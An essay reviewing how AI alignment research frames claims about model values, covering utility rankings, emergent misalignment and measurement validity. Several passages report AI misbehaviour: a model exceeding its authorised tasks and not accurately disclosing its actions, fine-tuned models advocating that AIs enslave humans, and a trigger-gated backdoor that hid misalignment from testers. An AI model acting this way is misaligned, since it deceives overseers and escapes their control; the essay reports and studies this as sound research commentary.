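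This reply is good, but something other than a belief that some lives are worth less could be tipping the answers. A person who values everyone equally might, if forced to choose, save people in the poorer country because they are less likely to get treatment otherwise. That would fit the order that the paper reports for Pakistan, China and the United States, though it explains the gap between Japan and the United States less well. The neutral answer also doesn't prove that GPT-4o would treat people equally, since training may have taught it to give that answer to sensitive questions. Khan and colleagues tested only one model in this experiment, and they note that they averaged ratings, whereas the original study fitted utility curves.

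The question's wording allows another explanation. Its options are worded as observations about the world, and the model chooses which "implied state of the world" it would prefer. News that relief workers had saved 100 people from famine in Japan would imply that Japan had a famine, which would be alarming. Someone could prefer to hear of a rescue elsewhere without valuing Japanese lives any less. The problem is smaller for illnesses that are common everywhere, and researchers could largely avoid it by stating that both groups are already ill and that the model can save only one group.

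### Do the utilities predict what models do?

The ranking would matter more if it influenced a model's work. *Utility Engineering* tested this with open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire at a particular museum. The largest models named the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time, which shows that the ranking isn't confined to answers of "A" or "B". But the test only compares two ways of asking about hypothetical choices, so it doesn't show whether the ranking influences a model's work.

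Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether a model's preferences affect the quality of its work. They fitted utilities for seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, over religions, animal species, countries and policies. The utilities correctly predicted an average of 94 per cent of the choices left out of the fitting, so they again found the orderly rankings of the earlier study.

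Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese for tasks framed as competitions. According to the prompt, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. Three language models judged each pair of entries without seeing the promised outcomes.

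| What differed between the two prompts | Which entry the researchers tracked | How often it won |
|---|---|---|
| The model's preferred or less preferred outcome | Preferred outcome | 51.2% |
| An appeal to make a strong effort, or none | Appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" or merely "skilled" in the description of the model | "World-class" | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome, or no stated outcome | Harmful outcome | 40.5% |

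A rate of 50 per cent would mean no difference. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the preferred outcomes runs from 48.7 to 53.6 per cent, so a large effect is unlikely. The other comparisons show that the judges could tell better work from worse, and that models could produce both when the prompt changed. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent preferences in a choice test are not evidence that those preferences act as incentives or affect behaviour elsewhere.

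The experiment is evidence against one possible effect of the rankings, but unequal values could still cause harm in other ways. A doctor may care more about her own children than about strangers and still treat every patient equally well, but her preferences might matter if she had to divide scarce medicine between her children and strangers. A similar test for a model would be to have it allocate aid or advise a charity. Zhou and Ackerman report that Slama and colleagues (2026) found models' donation advice and refusal patterns to be consistent with the models' preferences, while effects on task performance were mixed or absent.

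Evidence from other choices is also less consistent than the original rankings. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), which studies models' choices between real-world tasks, cites Yamin and colleagues (2026), who compared models' stated preferences with those revealed by behaviour and found only moderate internal coherence. Mazeika and colleagues had found that models' utilities become more alike as the models get larger, but *AI Revealed Preferences* reports that models' behaviour differs when they act freely as agents. Models could therefore state similar preferences and still act differently.

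*Utility Engineering* found that larger models tended to give lower utility to futures in which someone had reversed the models' strongest preferences. Mazeika and colleagues write that this doesn't indicate that today's models actively resist changes to their values. The same caution should apply to the paper's fitted exchange rates between lives, which don't indicate that GPT-4o would sacrifice ten Americans to save one Japanese person.

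### A citizen assembly as the standard

Mazeika and colleagues also propose a standard for what models should value. They suggest rewriting a model's utilities to match those of a citizen assembly, a group chosen by lot to represent the public and discuss contentious questions. This standard rests on a fair procedure, which is better than leaving readers to decide for themselves what is shocking.

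The demonstration used a synthetic assembly, with citizen profiles drawn from United States census data. It can show that training moves a model towards a chosen target, but a simulated assembly doesn't have the authority of a real one. An assembly of Americans may be a reasonable judge of American policies, but it is hard to see why it alone should decide how a model weighs American lives against Pakistani ones. Equal treatment of those lives is easier to defend as a moral principle than as the result of a vote.

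### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned existing language models, or trained them further, on examples in which an assistant responds with code that contains security holes. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the models then behaved in toxic and problematic ways on general prompts as well. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Betley and colleagues called it emergent misalignment because the bad answers went far beyond the narrow task in the training data.

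To measure the effect, the researchers asked open questions unrelated to code. They used GPT-4o to score each answer from 0 to 100 for agreement with human values and, separately, for coherence. They discarded answers that scored below 50 for coherence and counted a remaining answer as misaligned if its alignment score was below 30. On eight questions the researchers had selected, the altered GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, while the original gave essentially none. On a wider set of questions registered in advance, the altered model's rate was about 6 per cent.

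In this scoring, "misaligned" describes an answer that a language model rated very low against a general description of human values. The cut-off of 30 is a convention, so an answer that encouraged a user to deceive her husband would not count if the judge gave it 35, although many people would object to it. The difference between 20 and 6 per cent shows how much the rate depends on the questions. Neither figure is an estimate of how often the altered model would give bad answers to ordinary users.

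The comparison between models is more reliable than the rates, because the researchers used the same questions, judge and threshold for each model. Models trained on secure code didn't show the effect, and neither did models trained on insecure code that the examples presented as educational. So the effect depended on the context in which the assistant supplied the insecure code, as well as on the security holes themselves.

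The normative step is also easier to defend here than in *Utility Engineering*. In some answers, the altered models wrote that AIs should enslave humans, which is wrong by nearly any minimal moral standard. The models were free to write something else, so a forced choice between two bad options can't explain these answers. If the standard is that an assistant must never advocate enslaving people, one such answer shows that the model fails it, provided a person has read the answer and confirmed that the model wasn't quoting someone or writing fiction. The judge's score can help find such answers, but the reason for condemning them doesn't depend on the score.

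The study also illustrates why good answers are weaker evidence than bad ones. In another experiment, Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger. Its broader misaligned behaviour also appeared only with the trigger. A tester who didn't know the trigger could have collected thousands of good answers and concluded that the model was safe.

It is less clear what the bad answers imply about the model. Only 20 per cent of the scored answers were misaligned by the study's own measure, so a stable wish to enslave people would be an odd explanation on its own. The model may have learned to imitate a malicious character some of the time, or it may have lost some of the restraint that earlier training gave it. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* favours an explanation of the second kind, in which narrow fine-tuning "erodes" safety alignment (the word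 is from its subtitle). Which explanation is right matters for an attribution claim and for deciding how to repair the model, but the model's advice is unacceptable under any of them.

The result also applies to the altered models, not to GPT-4o as OpenAI released it. The original model's near-zero rate of misaligned answers on the selected questions can't show that it is aligned, but it means that the fine-tuned version's answers are not evidence that the original is misaligned. Even for the altered models, an answer that advocates enslaving people is different from an attempt to enslave them. The study shows that training on a narrow task can worsen a model's answers on subjects the training never covered. Zhou and Ackerman use similarly limited wording when they cite it among evidence that models' behaviour can shift in misaligned ways "under some training and deployment contexts".

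### A verdict about conduct

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's behaviour in internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorised to perform without checking back, and that in some tests it didn't accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". That is a standard of conduct, and it matters because people who delegate work need to control what a system does on their behalf. OpenAI didn't have to establish what the model values to conclude that it fell short of this standard.

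## How should a paper word its claim?

OpenAI named the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra had missed, so readers who think the standard is too strict or too lax can argue with it. They can't do that when a paper simply calls a model misaligned, because they don't know what standard the author used. Much of critics' published advice would fix this by making authors state more of their argument.

### What critics ask authors to write

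Dönmez and Falenska want authors to state the normative concept as well as the alignment target. An author who writes "we align the model with fairness" has named only a target. She should also explain why she wants fairness, because the reason affects what she should test. A bank that wants fair loan advice because the law forbids discrimination should test the characteristics the law lists. If it wants fair advice because everyone deserves equal respect, it may also have to test whether the model treats people differently for writing in dialect.

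They also ask authors who measured only general preferences to avoid the term "human values" unless they can justify inferring values from preferences. This would stop authors from presenting their raters' preferences as a finding about humanity. The inference is harder to justify than it looks, since Yao and colleagues found that people seldom mention their values when explaining why they preferred an answer.

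Authors should also state whose judgements the data represent, how they handled disagreement, and how far they think the result generalises. Dönmez and Falenska add that the data, training and evaluation should all concern the same level, such as individual preferences or cultural patterns. Otherwise a team could train a model on the personal tastes of a few hundred Americans, test it against Japanese national averages, and report the result as if both concerned the same kind of values. Dönmez and Falenska also recommend treating theories about whole cultures as hypotheses, not as rules about individual users, because a Japanese user may not want what the average Japanese respondent wants.

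Vida and colleagues make three recommendations, two of which concern wording. Authors should name any ethical theory their model relies on, and explain any philosophical term they use in a sense other than the philosophical one. They should use words such as "ethics", "values" and "norms" consistently, define any new term, and check whether earlier papers have used it differently. Of the papers Vida and colleagues surveyed, one introduced "moral intuition" and another introduced "moral vignette", neither with a clear definition, so later researchers can't tell whether they are studying the same thing.

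Vida and colleagues also recommend building established ethical theories into systems that explore such theories, which they expect to make the systems' moral judgements more consistent and less arbitrary. This would help most where a system gives verdicts, because a reader who knows that the verdicts are consequentialist knows what she would have to reject to disagree with them. But they also point out that no ethical framework is universally accepted, so naming a theory discloses a premise without defending it. An author who only reports what a model answered doesn't need an ethical theory.

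Chetvergov and colleagues add a rule for results that fall short, which is to keep the narrower finding when the data don't support the stronger comparison. In *STONIC*, a positive result for ratings and choices allows them to write that "higher isolated endorsement predicted conflict choice", and nothing about the model's free answers. The same rule suggests wording for other common results:

| What the researcher has | What she can write | What needs more evidence |
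|---|---|---|
| Ratings of a model's answers by 60 paid workers | "Our raters preferred these answers" | "The answers reflect human values" |
| Choices with the options in one order | "The model chose the first option in this order" | "The model prefers that option" |
| Ratings that predict later choices | "The model tended to choose what it had rated higher" | "The model acts on its values" |
| Labels that a program gave to free answers | "The program found security most often" | "The model puts security first" |

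### Matching a claim to its evidence

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) offers a general method that starts from the claim and works back to the evidence. Suppose a system can solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. An author might claim that it can also solve linear algebra questions from a textbook, or that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert. The second claim goes much further beyond the test, so it needs much more support. Without that support, the scores can still be good evidence for the first claim. The researchers quote the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who wrote in 1955 that "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences".

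The method separates criteria, which researchers can measure directly, from constructs, which they can't. A low questionnaire rating for tradition could lead to claims about either:

- "The model rated tradition 2 out of 6" reports a criterion that the researcher measured. She has to show that her questions cover tradition adequately and that the result holds wherever she says it does.
- "The model will advise users to skip family rituals" is about a criterion that she could have measured but didn't. She needs evidence that the ratings predict the advice.
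- "The model does not value tradition" is about a construct. Other measures of tradition should agree with hers, and her measure should give different results from measures of unrelated things, such as a habit of giving low ratings.

The prediction about advice may interest a developer most. If questionnaire ratings reliably predicted a model's advice, a developer could use them without deciding whether the model has values or what having them would mean. Salaudeen and colleagues accept that a test can be valid for predicting an outcome even when people dispute what it measures. The ratings don't yet appear reliable enough, since Huang and colleagues found only a weak correlation between questionnaire scores and choices.

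Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, focus on the earlier stage of deciding what a word will mean. They adapt a political science framework with four levels: the broad concept with all its meanings, an explicit definition, the instruments, and the resulting measurements. They argue that machine-learning researchers often go straight from the broad concept to the instruments, without an explicit definition.

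The main example is text that demeans social groups. A team might choose certain groups, list linguistic patterns such as comparing people to animals, and only then write instructions for annotators. Members of those groups could read the list and object that it omits calling people with disabilities "inspirational", an omission they would find much harder to spot in a finished program. Writing the definition separately from the code would also help with "human values", since a religious leader or a nurse could challenge the definition without being able to read the code.

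*STONIC*'s rule limits a claim after the results are in, but a researcher can also limit it beforehand. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities, Risks, and Impacts* (2024) covers any task that fits the template "[amount] of a [concept] in a [population] of [instances]". For a funeral assistant, this could be the proportion (amount) of replies that support following family custom (concept) among all the replies it gives to bereaved families (population of instances). A researcher who has only questionnaire answers can't fill in the population this way, because she has no sample of those replies.

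These frameworks do not provide the bridging premise. Wallach and colleagues include "consequential validity", which covers the effects of measuring something and using the results. For example, a developer who uses a measure of demeaning text to suppress such text may also silence people writing about their own experiences. That raises a moral question about how the measure is used, not about which values a model should have.

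### One abstract, three claims

Consider an invented abstract:

> We gave model X a standard values questionnaire. It rated benevolence and universalism highest and power lowest. Model X is well aligned with human values.

The last sentence could be a resemblance claim or a normative alignment claim. An expression claim drops it and adds the conditions of the test:

> We gave the March 2026 version of model X a 40-item Schwartz questionnaire in English, 20 times in each of five wordings. Relative to its average rating, the model rated benevolence and universalism highest and power lowest in every wording.

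This version is about 15 words longer, but readers learn which model the result covers, that the result held under some rewording, and that it may not hold in other languages or in conversation.

For a resemblance claim, the author keeps that text and adds a comparison:

> We compared the model's average profile with that of 2,000 adults in Canada who answered the same questionnaire in 2025. The model was closer to the Canadian average than 80 per cent of the respondents were.

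The revised wording names the reference population and lets readers judge how unusual the model would be among Canadians. A distance of 0.9 would mean little on its own. The wording also replaces "human values" with "the Canadian average", because that is what the author compared the model with. To write that the model resembles Canadians more than other people, she would also need data from other countries.

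A normative alignment claim also builds on the expression claim, but it doesn't need the Canadians:

> A public assistant that describes its priorities should not rank power over people above concern for them, because some users will take its answer as guidance. Model X met this standard in all 100 runs, rating benevolence and universalism above power each time.

The revised abstract adds a standard, a reason for it, and a rule for deciding whether the model met it. A critic might reply that an assistant should decline to rate its own values. The author and the critic can now argue about the standard, which the original abstract didn't mention.

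This verdict is much narrower than "well aligned with human values" because a questionnaire can't support a much broader one. Some readers may still wonder why it was worth publishing. To claim that the model gives considerate advice to people who have power over others, the author has to test that advice, perhaps with requests from managers who want to pressure an employee. She should also keep the words "in all 100 runs", because a model that fails occasionally could still pass that many.

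### What precise wording costs

Some of the extra length is easy to avoid. "Value Expression in Model X on a Schwartz Questionnaire" is only two words longer than "Is Model X Aligned with Human Values?" Details that don't fit in an abstract can go in an appendix. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) provide a checklist for this purpose in *Measuring what Matters*. They don't expect every benchmark to satisfy every item, but they ask authors to explain any they skip.

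Giving up a single overall score is a more serious drawback. If one paper compares models with Canadians and another tests them against a company's policy, nobody can combine the results into a ranking. Chetvergov and colleagues recommend a measurement card, which reports each supported effect with its coverage, its sensitivity to the order of options, and the scorer. For GLM-4.7, the card would keep three profiles, because the leading value was stimulation in ratings, self-direction in choices, and security in free answers. A customer choosing between two models may find such a card less helpful than a single number.

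The number would often have been misleading, though. Chetvergov and colleagues warn that calling their consistency ranking "value alignment" would hide the 18 configurations they couldn't rank. Researchers can still compare models fairly when they use the same questions, wordings and reference population, and a precisely worded claim makes it easier to see when they have.

The advice to ground concepts in theory carries a different risk, because most available theories are about people. Someone who tells a pollster that security matters to her usually means her own safety or that of her family or country, but it isn't obvious whose security a model's answer concerns. Wallach and colleagues warn against naively using instruments designed for people on AI systems, and Salaudeen and colleagues note that researchers still lack an explicit map of how constructs for AI relate to one another and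 to observable behaviour. An author who cites Schwartz may therefore sound more certain about what she measured than she is.

A researcher can reduce the risk of implying that a model is motivated as a person would be by using Schwartz's theory of values only to label the model's answers. For example, she could write, "The model endorsed statements that Schwartz's questionnaire classes as security." A definition of values made specially for models might fit them better, but it would make comparison with people harder, and other researchers might not adopt it.

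Careful definitions also take time and money. Wallach and colleagues reply that researchers who already think about their assumptions won't find it hard to write them down, and that they can use the framework without consulting social scientists. That is fair for the wording but less convincing for the measurement, since their own example involves training annotators and running pilot studies. A small team that can't afford this can still make a narrower claim at no extra cost.

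### Developers need a verdict

A developer could object that this careful wording doesn't help her decide whether to release a model. A paper can list the values the model expressed under five wordings of a questionnaire, but she can't limit the released model's use to those wordings.

A manager who needs a verdict on an AI assistant can have one if she names the standard. Suppose a funeral company's policy requires its assistant to ask about a family's customs before recommending a service. The report to the manager could read: "Version 3 passed the customs test. Independent reviewers found that it asked about customs in 487 of 500 test requests, and our minimum was 475." She can act on the word "passed", and she can see that nobody has yet tested whether the assistant keeps addresses private.

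The developer has to defend the threshold as well as the policy. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that even a perfect measurement can lead to an invalid claim if the threshold doesn't suit the situation or the consequences of an error. A threshold of 95 per cent may be reasonable for asking about customs, since a family can raise the subject itself, but it would be far too low for keeping addresses private. Wallach and colleagues likewise want stronger evidence when people will use a measurement for high-stakes decisions.

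A company could still choose an easy standard and advertise that its model passed, but if it names the standard, customers and regulators can see how little it tested. Regulators sometimes need verdicts too. As Salaudeen and colleagues note, Article 51 of the EU's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk, and the classification affects what developers must do. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) distinguishes evidence for an interpretation of a benchmark from evidence for a deployment criterion. A developer with the latter can decide whether to deploy a model without claiming to know what it values.

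Other people will shorten a paper's claim. The people who measure a system are often not the ones who make claims about it, and a journalist may turn "passed the customs test" into "aligned" whatever the paper says. The best protection is probably a short sentence that is still true when quoted alone.

### Have authors and venues adopted these practices?

The fullest evidence predates most of these recommendations. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78 per cent of the papers defined what they set out to measure, but the reviewers judged nearly half of those definitions contested. Alignment benchmarks, about 8 per cent of the total, often had contested definitions of targets such as "harmlessness". Only 53 per cent of all the papers gave evidence that their benchmark measured the intended concept, and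 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

There have been some signs of uptake since then. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a review published in October 2026, uses the framework by Salaudeen and colleagues to judge how well existing evaluations support claims about loss of control. It applies three of the framework's five types of validity. One of the omitted types requires comparison with an established standard, which does not exist for the concepts under review. Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI has turned the framework into a guide for policymakers, *Validating Claims About AI*, which reduces it to three questions. Gupta and colleagues narrowed the abstract of *VAL-Bench* in its second version, though there is no evidence that these critics prompted the change.

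*Evaluation Cards* (2026) collected 730 recommended practices from 52 studies of AI evaluation and found agreement that reporting is a weak point. It is unclear whether venues enforce any of these practices. Vida and colleagues mention that many leading NLP conferences have a track for papers on ethics, but such a track doesn't require other papers to justify the word "aligned". Because nobody has counted how often papers on values present a measurement as a verdict on alignment, there is no baseline for judging whether their wording has improved.
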